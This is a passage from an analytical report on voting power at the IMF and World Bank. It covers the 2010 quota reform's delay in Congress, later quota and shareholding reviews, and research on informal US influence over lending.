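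Cost was a weaker objection. The reform would move about $57 billion of existing US commitments from the New Arrangements to Borrow to the US quota, leaving the total unchanged. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had never lost money on its quota. But budget rules could require new funds for the transfer. In 2009 Congress had to set aside $5 billion for possible losses on about $108 billion in new commitments to the IMF.

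Opponents had a better case on control. The IMF could use NAB money only after lenders with 85 per cent of NAB commitments agreed to activate the arrangement. The United States had pledged about $106 billion of the NAB's $510 billion, more than a fifth, so it could block activation. It has no veto over loans from quota money. The transfer therefore reduced American control over the money it moved, although the United States kept its veto over changes to quotas and the charter.

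Other opponents doubted that countries such as China supported the IMF's existing norms, and feared that giving them more votes would move its policies further from American preferences. Supporters replied that giving these countries a larger role in the IMF was better than encouraging them to build alternatives.

Party politics also mattered. According to Wade and Vestergaard, many Republicans did not want to approve anything the Obama administration wanted, and saw the IMF as an institution that rescues governments from the consequences of their own policies. They also say that American voters cared so little about the IMF that legislators could demand large concessions in return for supporting it. Wade and Vestergaard interviewed people at the IMF, so their account is better evidence of how people there saw Congress than of what legislators thought. But the concessions Congress later obtained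 fit their account.

### What other members did while they waited

Other members kept the IMF funded by lending to it. By March 2015, about 32 countries had promised $418 billion in bilateral loans, on top of the $510 billion available through the NAB. The United States was not among them. Quotas provided only about a quarter of the money the IMF could use.

Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* (2015) says developing countries provided most of the interim increase in resources. This probably overstates their share, since the United States alone had pledged a fifth of the NAB, and Japan and European countries also lent heavily. But China, India, Brazil and others did lend, and the loans brought them no additional votes.

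The loans also made the reform less urgent. They let the IMF keep responding to crises, which its borrowers needed, but gave opponents in Congress their simplest argument, that the IMF already had enough money. Members that wanted more votes could have threatened to stop lending. Wade and Vestergaard described this threat as one of the main weapons of the five countries then in BRICS, but found them cautious about using it because they also wanted the IMF to remain effective.

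The next General Review was due by December 2015, and an extension needed 85 per cent of the votes. With a few allies, BRICS could also have blocked an extension and created what the two researchers call a constitutional crisis, but they did not. A junior member's strongest threats would have harmed an institution that it might itself need, while the United States had much less reason to fear a cut in IMF lending.

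Members relied on deadlines and public criticism instead. In January 2014 the Executive Board proposed that governors express "deep regret" at the delay, according to the IMF (2014). The Washington Times (2014) reported that in April Christine Lagarde, who had succeeded Strauss-Kahn, spoke of a "Plan B" for going ahead without the United States. Members then gave the United States until the end of the year to ratify the reform. When that deadline passed, governors told the Executive Board to find interim steps by 30 June 2015.

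The Board could not agree on an interim solution. In May, Carmichael had observed in *It's Not Over until It's Over* (2015) that there was no consensus on what one would involve. On 11 June the Board reported its "deep disappointment", urged the United States to ratify the reform and gave itself until mid-December to complete its work (IMF 2015).

One proposal was to separate the quota increase from the board amendment. The increase already had the consents it needed, so it could then have taken effect without Congress. To reassure the United States, Wade and Vestergaard suggested that the board could promise not to raise any matter needing 85 per cent of the votes while the US share was below 15 per cent. But separating the two measures required a new resolution, passed by the same 85 per cent majority. Directors and staff told Wade and Vestergaard that no US administration would exchange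 a legal veto for an informal promise.

A second proposal was to raise the quotas of only the most under-represented countries, as members had done in 2006 and 2008. India's director, Rakesh Mohan, said in September 2015 that members had become more open to this. It would still have needed the US governor's vote, but apparently not approval from Congress, since the US quota would have stayed the same. This made it the most realistic workaround, and most experts expected members to choose it if they adopted any interim measure, according to the Congressional Research Service.

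Truman also considered a new structure that could exclude the United States and would have no US veto. This was the most direct way around the problem, but it would have required other members to finance and run the structure without the IMF's largest contributor. They did not attempt this at the IMF, though some founded new development banks during the delay.

European governments carried out part of their promise early. Members choose their own constituencies, so changing who held a seat required neither an amendment nor approval from Congress. In November 2012 the Belgian and Dutch groups merged. Austria took the seat Belgium had vacated, in a new group that planned to rotate the seat among Austria, Turkey, the Czech Republic and Hungary. Switzerland agreed to rotate its seat with Poland. These steps gave Turkey and central and eastern European countries more access to the board, but brought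 few new seats to developing countries elsewhere.

### What Congress obtained

Congress finally approved the reform on 18 December 2015, as part of a large spending bill. The bill raised the US quota by $56.7 billion and cut the US commitment to the NAB by the same amount. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015), it also set several conditions:

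- The Treasury had to certify, before the transfer, that it had taken all necessary steps to seek an end to the IMF's "systemic exemption".
- The US director had to consult Congress before approving exceptionally large loans, and the Treasury had to report on each borrower's ability to repay.
- US participation in the NAB would end in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it.
- The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had to provide further reports on the IMF and on the cost of US contributions.

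Most of these terms concerned relations between Congress and the administration, but the one on the systemic exemption affected other IMF members. The IMF had introduced the exemption in 2010 to allow a large loan to Greece. If refusing a loan could destabilise other economies, the exemption let the IMF lend to a country whose debt might be unsustainable. Without it, the loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal would probably have broken the IMF's rules.

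On 29 January 2016, the IMF announced a new policy on exceptionally large loans, which removed the exemption. Congress was not solely responsible, because IMF staff had supported the removal for some years. Still, the episode shows how a veto can have effects beyond the decisions it covers. The United States has no veto over lending policy, but Congress used its power over quotas and the charter to press for a change in that policy.

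It is harder to say whether pressure from other members helped. Wade and Vestergaard found that criticism from China, Russia, Brazil and India at international meetings embarrassed US officials, and the final approval came within days of the Board's mid-December deadline. But Congress was also passing its annual spending legislation, which gave both parties something to trade. The conditions Congress attached suggest a domestic bargain, though foreign pressure may have made the administration more willing to make concessions.

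Once the United States had accepted the amendment, 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes supported it. The amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, and members could then pay for their new quotas. The IMF expected most of them to pay within a month (*Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective*, 2016).

By then the new shares were already out of date. China produced 12.7 per cent of world output in 2013, about twice the quota share it received in 2016. The next General Review should have narrowed this gap by January 2014, but the Executive Board had postponed its work to help the 2010 package through. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas*, a report to governors from January 2016, proposed the 2017 annual meetings as the new target date. The under-represented members therefore waited longer for the following review as well as for the one they had already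 agreed.

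## Why later reviews left voting shares where they were

The IMF has not redistributed quotas since the 2010 reform took effect in January 2016. It has completed two General Reviews since then. The 15th kept quotas the same, and the 16th proposed raising them all by half, which would leave members' shares unchanged. The World Bank agreed to one modest realignment, in 2018, and to none in its 2020 and 2025 reviews.

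The US veto explains fairly well why voting shares stayed where they were at the IMF, where any change to quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes. It is a weaker explanation for the World Bank, which can issue new shares with 75 per cent. The United States has 15.98 per cent of the votes there and cannot block such a decision alone, so other members must have refused as well.

### What the IMF's formula would give each member

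Reviews start from a formula that members agreed in 2008. It converts four measures of a country's economy into a "calculated" quota share. Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a commentary on a Bulgarian news site, lists the weights:

- output, 50 per cent;
- openness, meaning payments to and from other countries for trade and income, 30 per cent;
- variability of those receipts and of capital flows, 15 per cent;
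- official reserves, 5 per cent.

Each measure is the member's share of the world total. Output is itself a blend, with 60 per cent of the weight on output at market exchange rates and 40 per cent on output at purchasing power parity. The full calculation is:

Calculated share = (0.50Y + 0.30O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95, rescaled so that all members' shares add up to 100 per cent

Y, O, V and R stand for the four measures in the order above. The exponent, called the compression factor, narrows the gap between large and small members. Before compression, a country with a 20 per cent share has 200 times the share of a country with 0.1 per cent. Afterwards it has about 153 times as much.

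Output has half the weight in the quota formula, so output shares give a rough idea of how far actual quotas have drifted from it. The table below combines China's 17.7 per cent share of world output in 2024 with Pogled.info's 2025 figures at purchasing power parity, which are 19.61 per cent for China and 14.83 per cent for the United States. The other inputs are approximate. They are 26 per cent for the United States and 3.6 per cent for Japan at market rates, and 3.3 per cent for Japan at purchasing power parity. The table ignores the formula's compression factor.

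| Member | Actual quota share | Share of world output, blended | Points from output alone | Average share of the other measures needed to justify the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43% | 21.5% | 10.8 | 13.3% |
| China | 6.40% | 18.5% | 9.2 | None |
| Japan | 6.47% | 3.5% | 1.7 | 9.5% |

Under the quota formula, China would be entitled to a larger quota than it has even if it had no foreign trade and no reserves. To justify its own quota, Japan would need to average about 9.5 per cent on the three measures other than GDP. It comes close on reserves, which carry little weight, but has less than 5 per cent of world trade. Japan's quota is therefore too large by the formula, and it is still slightly larger than China's, although China's economy is about five times as big.

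The United States is a closer case. The formula probably gives it somewhat less than its present quota. Its output would justify a larger share, but it holds very few reserves, and compression reduces the result for the largest members.

Pogled.info argues that the United States would lose its veto if quotas followed economic weight alone. That is true only if economic weight is measured by output at purchasing power parity. Under the current quota formula's blend of output measures, the United States would have well over the 15 per cent it needs for a veto. The choice of formula therefore matters to Washington, and in October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that any future realignment should use a new formula, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

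A formula with more weight on output would favour both the United States and China. Small European countries with heavy cross-border trade would be among the losers, because they benefit from the weight on openness. Most members can therefore agree that the present formula is out of date and still disagree about what should replace it.

### Two reviews without a realignment

The 15th review ended in February 2020 with no change to quotas. The United States had opposed an increase, and members agreed instead to double the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB). This suited the United States, which can block the use of NAB money. Congress approved the US part of the larger NAB in March 2020, in its emergency pandemic legislation. Congress can evidently approve IMF funding within months when the administration wants it and a large bill is already on its way to passage.

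In the 16th review, governors adopted a resolution on 15 December 2023 that proposed raising every quota by 50 per cent. According to Context.ph, a Philippine news site, the IMF said that many members would have supported a realignment of quota shares along with the increase. An increase without a realignment was easier to pass because it did not reduce the share of any member whose vote might be needed.

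*Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, attributes the lack of redistribution to powerful countries' unwillingness to give up voting share, citing Japan's position just above China as an example. The report cites no negotiator to support this interpretation, but the figures are consistent with it. Even a small realignment based on output would have put China above Japan, whereas the 50 per cent increase would keep Japan ahead.

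The increase would also leave the IMF's total lending capacity about the same, because members agreed to cut the NAB and end their bilateral loans once it took effect. It would make the IMF less dependent on loans that lenders can decline to renew. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (Fitzgerald 2026) describes an extra $1 trillion in lending capacity, but that is roughly the IMF's whole capacity.

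Basic votes now grow with quotas, so a 50 per cent increase in quotas would leave Malawi's voting share at 0.056 per cent. If the number of basic votes were still fixed, its share would fall to about 0.048 per cent.

#### Waiting for consents again

The increase has not taken effect. Members with at least 85 per cent of quotas have to consent in writing first, compared with 70 per cent for the 2010 package. Lenders with 90 per cent of NAB commitments also have to accept the cut in the NAB.

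According to the IMF, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented by 29 October 2025. Another 59 had not, including the United States, Italy, Mexico and Argentina. US consent would have raised the total to 90.21 per cent, enough to meet the condition on quotas. Even if every other member consented, the total without the United States would be only 82.57 per cent, which falls short.

In 2010 the United States made the quota increase depend on a charter amendment, which gave it control over the timing. In 2023 the higher consent requirement had the same effect without an amendment. It also protected the US veto, since other members' quotas could not rise while the US quota stayed the same.

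The original deadline for consents was in mid-November 2024. The Executive Board has extended it four times, by six months each time:

| Date of the Board's decision | New deadline |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

The governors' resolution lets the Board extend the deadline as it sees fit. Staff proposed at least two of these extensions for approval without a meeting. Each extension also keeps open the 2010 quota increases, to which two members had still not consented by October 2025.

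The US administration says it supports the increase. In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve it, Fitzgerald reported. In mid-October, Bessent was still working to secure that approval, according to IANS. In the same statement he said that the IMF had "sufficient resources to accomplish its mission", which gives Congress little reason to hurry. Unless Congress acts before a deadline expires, another extension is most likely.

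Other members have again limited the harm from waiting for the quota increase. By October 2025, 36 lenders had extended bilateral loans worth SDR 122.6 billion, or 86 per cent of the total that members had pledged in 2020. Most of these extensions last until the increase takes effect or the end of 2027, whichever comes first. Delays by the remaining six lenders had cut the IMF's lending capacity by only about 2 per cent. Bretton Woods Project (2024) notes that ministers described these loans as a precaution in case consents were late.

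Japan provides SDR 19.0 billion of the bilateral loans to the IMF, China 15.6 billion and Germany 15.3 billion, while the United States provides none. China also accounts for 8.7 per cent of the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), compared with 6.4 per cent of quotas, but neither kind of lending brings it any votes.

This delay directly harms under-represented members less than the previous one did, because this increase would not have raised their share. But it takes up time needed for the next review. Brazil has called for "concrete progress" on the 17th review, which it hopes will redistribute votes, and *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* presents approval of the 16th as a condition for moving on. The IMF's charter contains no such condition and requires a review at least every five years, so the 17th is due by December 2028 whether or not Congress has acted.

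### The Diriyah principles

When members gave up a realignment in the 16th review, they received a promise that by June 2025 the Executive Board would develop "possible approaches" to realignment in the 17th, including a new quota formula. The International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the group of ministers and central bank governors that advises the IMF's governors, repeated this commitment in October 2024.

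The Board missed its target date. The IMFC chair's statement of April 2025 moved the date to spring 2026 and reduced the task to "a set of principles to guide future discussions" (Bretton Woods Project, 2025). The change came from that month's Diriyah Declaration, which called for staged progress on quotas and governance. In October 2025 the IMFC still referred to principles and gave no date for a formula (IMFC, 2025).

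The Board considered the resulting Diriyah Guiding Principles on 6 April 2026, and the IMFC chair endorsed them that month, according to Bretton Woods Project (2026). There are eight, and the fifth deals with quota shares. As published by the IMF (2026), it holds that changes in quota shares should:

- follow a formula, together with "other considerations deemed relevant by the membership";
- better reflect members' positions in the world economy and reduce gaps in representation;
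- protect the quota shares of the poorest members;
- take place regularly, but avoid "excessive change" to any member's share in a single review.

Under-represented members can cite the principles' commitment to reduce gaps, while over-represented members can cite the limit on change and the fourth principle, which calls for reforms that are gradual and "widely acceptable". The principles don't specify how large a change is excessive or set a binding deadline for the Board. If the limit were one percentage point per review, for example, China would need about three reviews to reach the share that its output alone would justify.

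Two other principles relate to past disputes. The fourth keeps decisions "firmly anchored in IMF governing bodies", which seems to rule out another bargain like the G20's in 2010. The eighth calls for all members to carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner", but it creates no penalty. By then, the US Congress had gone more than two years without approving the 16th review.

The most concrete item is in the preamble, which records that members have agreed to develop a new formula because they disagree about whether the 2008 one still meets its own standards. According to Pogled.info, the governor of China's central bank, Pan Gongsheng, called in October 2026 for firm deadlines and a prompt revision of the formula. In three years, members had gone from promising approaches by a set date to promising a new formula without a deadline.

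### The World Bank's reviews from 2010 to 2020

The World Bank has reviewed its shareholding every five years since 2010. A review need not change anything, since governors decide whether the results justify an adjustment. The *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025) summarises the record, which is mixed. The review comes from the Development Committee, the joint ministerial committee that advises the governors of the Bank and the IMF on development.

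| Review | Result |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Realignment, more basic votes and a third board seat for sub-Saharan Africa |
| 2015 | Principles for later reviews and work on a formula, followed by a capital increase and realignment in 2018 |
| 2020 | No change to shares or votes |
| 2025 | No new shares and no more basic votes, but a set of measures on "voice" |

In 2010 the World Bank announced that developing and transition countries would have 47.19 per cent of IBRD votes, 3.13 percentage points more than before. Vestergaard and Wade argued in *Protecting Power* (2013) that most of this gain was cosmetic. The bank's "developing and transition" category included some high-income countries. The share held by low- and middle-income countries alone rose from about 35 per cent to about 38 per cent over the two stages of the reform, which began in 2008. High-income countries kept more than 60 per cent.

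Their calculation shows a real problem with the headline figure. Whether the gain was cosmetic depends on what one expected of the reform. A gain of three or four percentage points is more than low-income countries have obtained from any later review, but it did not give borrowing countries a majority or bring them near the shares their output would justify.

The 2018 agreement combined a general capital increase, which let members buy shares in proportion to their holdings, with a selective capital increase (SCI), which directed further shares to under-represented members. The agreement raised China's voting share from about 4.5 to 5.7 per cent. The United States had been reluctant to provide capital, and accepted the package together with measures that made loans more expensive for richer borrowers, including China. The US voting share stayed above 15 per cent.

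Even after an agreement, voting power shifts only as members pay for their shares. In September 2025, members had still not subscribed to 13.33 per cent of the IBRD shares allocated in 2018, and the bank extended the final subscription deadline from October 2025 to April 2026. Some members found the process complicated or had other budget priorities. Part of the remaining misalignment therefore comes from countries that had not bought shares already offered to them.

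### The 2025 review

The bank now judges its shareholding against the Dynamic Formula, which gives 80 per cent of the weight to economic output and 20 per cent to contributions to IDA, the bank's fund for the poorest countries. Like the IMF's formula, it has a compression factor. Under principles that governors endorsed in Lima in 2015, the votes of the smallest poor countries must also not be diluted, and shareholding brings "both rights and responsibilities".

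On this formula, 45 of the IBRD's 189 members were under-represented and 144 over-represented, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). The 45 held 47.5 per cent of the shares and the 144 held 52.5 per cent. Over-represented members are not necessarily powerful, since most small countries have more shares than their output warrants even though each has very few. The 25 low-income countries have 2 per cent of the votes between them.

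China is far below its benchmark. It holds about 6 per cent of IBRD shares, while the output part of the formula alone would give it almost 15 per cent before compression. The United States is probably below its benchmark too. It holds about 16.9 per cent of shares, but produces about 21.5 per cent of world output on the blend used above and has made 19.56 per cent of all commitments to IDA. It would be over-represented only if compression cut its formula result by about a fifth.

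The bank's directors looked at 17 simulations:

- **New shares (ten simulations).** These issued between 30,000 and 250,000 shares, some to every member and others only to under-represented or developing ones.
- **Shares left unallocated (six).** These distributed between 5,000 and 30,000 shares to under-represented developing countries, the smallest poor countries or both.
- **Basic votes (one).** This raised them from 5.55 to 8 per cent of all votes.

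All but the first three simulations protected the smallest poor countries from dilution. This group consisted of all low-income countries and those lower-middle-income countries with less than 0.4 per cent.

The smaller proposals would have changed little. The IBRD has about 2.76 million shares, so 30,000 new ones would add just over 1 per cent. If the United States received none of them, its voting share would fall from 15.98 to about 15.81 per cent. Giving 20,000 unallocated shares to the smallest poor countries would raise their combined voting share by less than 0.7 percentage points, if every country paid for its allotment.

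An increase in basic votes costs poor countries nothing, since they do not have to buy shares. Raising basic votes to 8 per cent would lift Malawi's voting share from 0.09 to 0.10 per cent and the combined share of all low-income countries from about 2.0 to 2.3 per cent. The United States' share would fall to about 15.58 per cent, and it would keep its veto.

Any member with more than 1/189 of the shares, or about 0.53 per cent, would lose voting share from this change, because its portion of the extra basic votes would be smaller than its portion of the capital. That includes under-represented members such as China, which would fall from 5.75 to 5.61 per cent. The countries with the strongest case for more shares therefore want a different reform from those with the strongest case for more basic votes.

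Neither new shares nor more basic votes had enough support. New shares needed 75 per cent of the voting power. More basic votes needed 85 per cent because they required a charter amendment, and although directors were willing to consider this, too few would back it.

### Who resisted

The committee did not name the members that opposed new shares. It reported only that some did not support any adjustment and that others wanted shareholding to keep up with the economy. The voting rules narrow the possibilities, because an adjustment could fall short only if members holding more than 25 per cent of the votes did not support it. Either the United States declined along with others holding about 9 per cent, or other members holding more than a quarter of the votes declined without it.

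The most plausible opponents of a realignment are over-represented members that the proposals did not protect, such as middle-sized advanced economies and some larger developing ones. They would bear almost all the losses, and they have far more votes than the poorest countries. Poor countries are unlikely to be the reason voting shares stayed where they were, because they have few votes and nearly every proposal protected the smallest of them.

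The United States may have been among them even though the formula probably favours it. China has by far the largest gap to close and would gain most from many of the proposals. Washington could reasonably prefer to keep its current share and limit China's rather than gain a little while China gained a lot. There is no direct evidence of how it weighed these interests in the 2025 review.

The IMF record also suggests that the US veto is not the only obstacle. European Union members together can block any change to quotas, and several would lose from a greater weight on output. Even without US objections, a realignment would need the consent of many of the countries that would lose voting share.

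#### The right to keep one's share

World Bank members have a further protection, a pre-emptive right like the one company shareholders often have. When the IBRD increases its capital, its charter requires it to give each member a reasonable opportunity to subscribe to the increase in proportion to its existing holding.

Members can claim new shares in proportion to the capital they already hold, so a member with 4 per cent could claim 1,200 of 30,000 new shares. If every member claimed its portion, all would keep the same percentages. A selective increase can therefore change those percentages only to the extent that some members claim less than their portion. Even a member that cannot block a decision may be able to keep its percentage by buying its portion of the new shares.

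The IMF gives its members weaker protection. It cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent, but a member has no right to match increases that others receive. If governors with 85 per cent of the votes approve a selective increase, a member left out of it has to accept a smaller share.

Pre-emptive rights strengthen Vestergaard and Wade's broader case that the bank's rules help Western states keep their dominant position. Realignment is still possible, and the 2010 and 2018 changes went through because members held back from using these rights in full. But over-represented members must agree to hold back, and they can ask for something in return.

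#### The case for leaving shares alone

Defenders of the existing distribution argue that votes should reflect what members contribute as well as how much they produce. The IBRD borrows cheaply because it has a top credit rating, which rests partly on shareholders' guarantees, while IDA depends on regular donations. Countries that have supported both for decades can argue that a formula based mainly on output leaves out some of the support the bank depends on. The Lima principles and the 20 per cent weight on IDA contributions reflect this view.

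The argument has some force against members that leave allotted shares unsubscribed. It has much less against China, which cannot provide more capital to the IBRD until other members allot it more shares, and which receives no votes for its already heavy lending to the IMF. The formula also counts IDA contributions, and even with these counted China was far below its benchmark, so a lack of contributions alone cannot explain its shortfall in votes.

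Protecting the poorest countries is a better reason for caution. A formula dominated by output would transfer votes from small countries to large ones, and without protection Malawi could lose votes to China or the United States. But the 25 low-income countries have only 2 per cent of the votes, so other members would give up little to protect them. The need for protection limits which countries should lose votes in a realignment, but it is not a reason to avoid one.

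#### Why 2010 and 2018 were different

Over-represented members accepted smaller voting shares in 2010 and 2018, when the World Bank was also raising capital. Members that wanted the bank to lend more had a reason to compromise over shares, and countries seeking a larger share could help pay for the capital increase. The reviews of 2020 and 2025 included no comparable package, and neither changed the distribution of votes.

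The IMF followed a similar pattern in 2010, when the financial crisis had left it short of money and the reform doubled quotas. The 16th review shows that a large quota increase alone does not shift voting shares. That increase mainly replaced borrowed money, and the countries that wanted a realignment were already lending, so they had less to offer in exchange. Four or five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that junior members gain most when an institution needs their money and has not yet received it.

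### What members adopted instead

The World Bank's directors agreed on a set of changes intended to strengthen the voice of borrowing countries without altering votes. They judged each proposal by its impact, its feasibility and whether the set as a whole would avoid extra cost. The Development Committee listed eight:

1. training for directors and their staff, linked to model job descriptions;
2. five more places in a programme that brings about 30 officials from borrowing countries to the bank for six months each year;
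3. a permanent research analyst for each director who represents 20 or more countries;
4. a board working group on low-income countries;
5. regular informal meetings between senior managers and the directors of those countries;
6. a formal record of recent improvements to the way the bank selects its president;
7. better access to the bank's main meetings for the largest constituencies, and earlier speaking slots for borrowers;
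8. partnerships with think tanks in developing countries.

The research analysts could make a practical difference, because a director who represents 20 or more countries has to follow far more business than a director who represents one. The bank had tested the post and judged the results positive. The working group also gives the board a forum it had lacked for raising the concerns of low-income countries across all the bank's policies.

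None of these measures lets a borrowing country pass or block anything it could not before. Some are also small or uncertain. For example, the extra places in the secondment programme depend on the bank finding money for them.

The proposals that would have changed representation more directly all failed. One would have allowed the largest constituencies a second alternate director, as the IMF already does. Another would have ended appointed directors, and a third would have required a second majority to choose the president. All three needed an amendment and 85 per cent of the votes. Directors also discussed a 26th board seat, for sub-Saharan Africa, but too few supported it, even though the IMF had added a seat for the region in 2024.

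Without a new capital increase, governors could still consider what to do with shares that members had failed to buy by the deadline of 16 April 2026. The bank's board promised to update them before the October 2026 annual meetings in Bangkok on these shares, the voice measures and preparations for the 2030 review. The largest simulation covered 30,000 such shares, so even a generous decision would move only about 1 per cent of the votes.

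## How the United States influences decisions without a vote

The United States cannot veto the loans and policies that make up most of the two institutions' work, but many scholars believe it gets its way on the loans it cares about most. If so, it must do this informally, through staff, leaders, the agenda or private pressure, all of which leave much less evidence than a vote.

### Stone's theory

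The best-known account is *Controlling Institutions* (2011) by the political scientist Randall Stone, which draws on the IMF's archives and interviews with its staff and directors. He argues that formal rules, such as voting shares, govern ordinary business and give most members enough influence to make membership worthwhile, but that informal practices let the leading state override those rules when it cares intensely about a decision. Other members accept this because they want the leading state to take part, and because it can often achieve its aims elsewhere if the institution refuses.

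A simple example, much cruder than Stone's model, shows why the leading state has to be selective about overriding the rules. Suppose a junior member gains 10 from each ordinary decision and loses 30 from each override. It gains overall from membership as long as overrides are less than a quarter of decisions. If it could gain 4 per decision by leaving, the limit would fall to 15 per cent.

Overuse also harms the leading state, because an institution that others see as its tool can no longer lend legitimacy to its policies. Stone thinks the IMF has already lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries for this reason. But the United States has reasons to preserve the IMF. It usually cannot respond to a foreign financial crisis as quickly as the IMF or with as much money, and after the Treasury used one of its own funds to help Mexico in 1995, Congress restricted that fund.

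According to Stone, the IMF's structure makes informal control possible. The Executive Board is weak and leaves much to a strong management, which the United States can approach privately. Leaders of poor countries often find that the only effective way to influence the IMF is to ask the United States to intervene, and the United States expects political concessions in return.

The theory predicts that US influence will show up as exceptions to the IMF's rules, and only for countries that matter to the United States and urgently need money. To test this, Stone follows IMF programmes through three stages: setting the size of the loan, negotiating its conditions, and enforcing them when the borrower fails to comply. His main data are the IMF's records of which conditions borrowers met, which ones the IMF changed or waived, and when it suspended a programme. He also examines crises in Mexico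 (1994–95), Indonesia and South Korea (1997), Russia (1998) and Argentina (2001).

The specific predictions matter because a looser version of the theory could explain any outcome, by citing informal power when the United States got its way and low stakes when it did not. Researchers therefore need to measure American interest in a country separately from how the IMF treated it. The five crises all involved large or strategically important countries, so they are better evidence of how the United States intervenes than of how often it does.

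### Loans and votes at the United Nations

*The High Politics of IMF Lending* (Thacker 1999) was the first systematic statistical study of political influence on IMF lending. It used data on 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994 to test whether countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly were more likely to receive an IMF loan.

Each year the US State Department lists the votes it considers important, about 10 to 15 in this period. Thacker scored a country 1 for voting with the United States, 0 for voting against it and 0.5 for abstaining or being absent, then took the average. This gave him two political measures, the country's alignment with the United States and its movement towards or away from it since the previous year. In simplified form, his model is:

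ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + economic factors + b₁ × alignment + b₂ × movement

Here p is the probability that a country receives a new loan in a given year. The economic factors include the country's balance of payments, debt, income per person, record with earlier IMF programmes, and American exports and investment there. They represent the country's need for money and the commercial interests that might lead the United States to support a loan.

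Movement had a clear effect. Thacker estimated b₂ at 2.86, so a country that switched one vote in ten from opposing the United States to supporting it raised its odds of a loan by about a third. Alignment alone had no statistically clear effect over the whole period. The table gives some of Thacker's estimates for an otherwise average country.

| Alignment before | Alignment after | Estimated chance of a loan |
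|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 21.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 17.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 14.7% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 8.0% |

On these estimates, an opponent that moved halfway towards the United States had a better chance than an ally that stayed completely loyal. But moves that large were unusual. A move of 0.16, one standard deviation in Thacker's data, would raise the chance for a country in the middle from 9.9 to about 14 per cent.

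Movement toward the United States may explain why the IMF lent during the Cold War to Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia, which were distancing themselves from the Soviet Union, but not to Czechoslovakia or Poland, which were more loyal to it. These loans would look odd if the IMF simply rewarded America's friends. In Thacker's data, only movement mattered in 1985–89, while both movement and alignment mattered in 1990–94, which suggests that the end of the Cold War did not make lending less political.

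Thacker tried to rule out other explanations. Countries that adopt democracy or open their markets may also change their UN votes, so the IMF could be rewarding the reforms rather than the votes. He added measures of democracy, trade openness, budget deficits and energy production, and the effect of movement in UN voting remained. US exports and investment had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that the IMF mainly protects American companies.

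Thacker's results are indirect evidence of American influence, because he assumes that the United States directs the IMF and checks whether lending fits that assumption. The data cover loans the IMF approved, not requests it refused, so a government that moved closer to the United States might just have become more willing to apply. Other rich countries also tend to vote with the United States, and any of them could have supported the loan.

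### Temporary seats on the Security Council

A country's UN votes may change for the same reasons as its need for a loan, so membership of the UN Security Council is a better test. The Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones, which serve two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row. Regional groups nominate the candidates, often by rotation, so the timing of a seat should have little to do with a country's need for money.

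Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, argue that the IMF's main shareholders use loans to win the support of elected members of the UN Security Council. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the ten elected members together have less than 2 per cent of the voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index. Their support is still useful, because extra votes provide insurance and a near-unanimous resolution makes military action look more legitimate. The study cites research that found Security Council support could add up to nine percentage points to a US president's approval rating.

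IMF loans may also be a better way than American aid for the United States to influence a borrower's vote. Using the IMF hides the political exchange from the public in both countries, and other members bear most of the cost. The IMF also pays loans in instalments, so shareholders can threaten to stop the money if the borrower votes against their wishes.

The 2009 version by Dreher and colleagues covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. They found that temporary members of the Security Council were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, even after accounting for economic and political conditions and lasting differences between countries. The result held when they repeated the analysis with many combinations of control variables. They also found some evidence that the IMF set fewer conditions for temporary members.

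Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), who also wrote the IMF study, found a similar pattern at the World Bank in *Development aid and international politics*, which covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Temporary members of the UN Security Council received more projects, but their loans were no larger. The IMF study cites earlier research showing that election to the council raised a country's American aid by an average of 54 per cent and its UN development aid by 7 per cent.

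The individual cases are less convincing. Tanzania first joined the council and began its first IMF programme in 1975, but it had also just suffered an oil shock, which the IMF gave as the main reason for its loans. Zimbabwe's IMF loan in 1983, when it was on the council, was about eight times as large as its loan in 1981, when it was not. The most dramatic story, that the IMF threatened Zimbabwe with new conditions after it failed to support a resolution on Iraq, comes from a journalist's book. Some striking coincidences are bound to occur among nearly 200 countries.

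The statistical pattern is harder to dismiss, because a need for more loans is difficult to explain just when a country's turn on the council came. But a government with a seat might expect more favorable treatment and apply more often. The pattern also does not isolate the influence of the United States, since Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom also had large voting shares at the IMF and an interest in what the council decided.

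### Evidence against US dominance

In the conference paper *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending*, Copelovitch and Powers (2021) argue that much of the evidence depends on UN votes. A government gives up little by casting these votes, and they show whether it agrees with the United States about a resolution, not whether it is important to the United States. Copelovitch and Powers therefore also compared countries by the treaties they had joined and the international organisations they belonged to, which are longer-term commitments and, in their view, better evidence of shared interests.

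Their models cover up to 159 countries from 1974 to 2014 and control for population, output, political system, past IMF programmes and lasting differences between countries. The table shows the results for a country one standard deviation further from the United States on each measure. The number of conditions is weighted, so some count more than others.

| Measure of distance | Chance of a new programme | Size of programme | Conditions |
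|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 3.4 points lower | No clear effect | 9.8 more |
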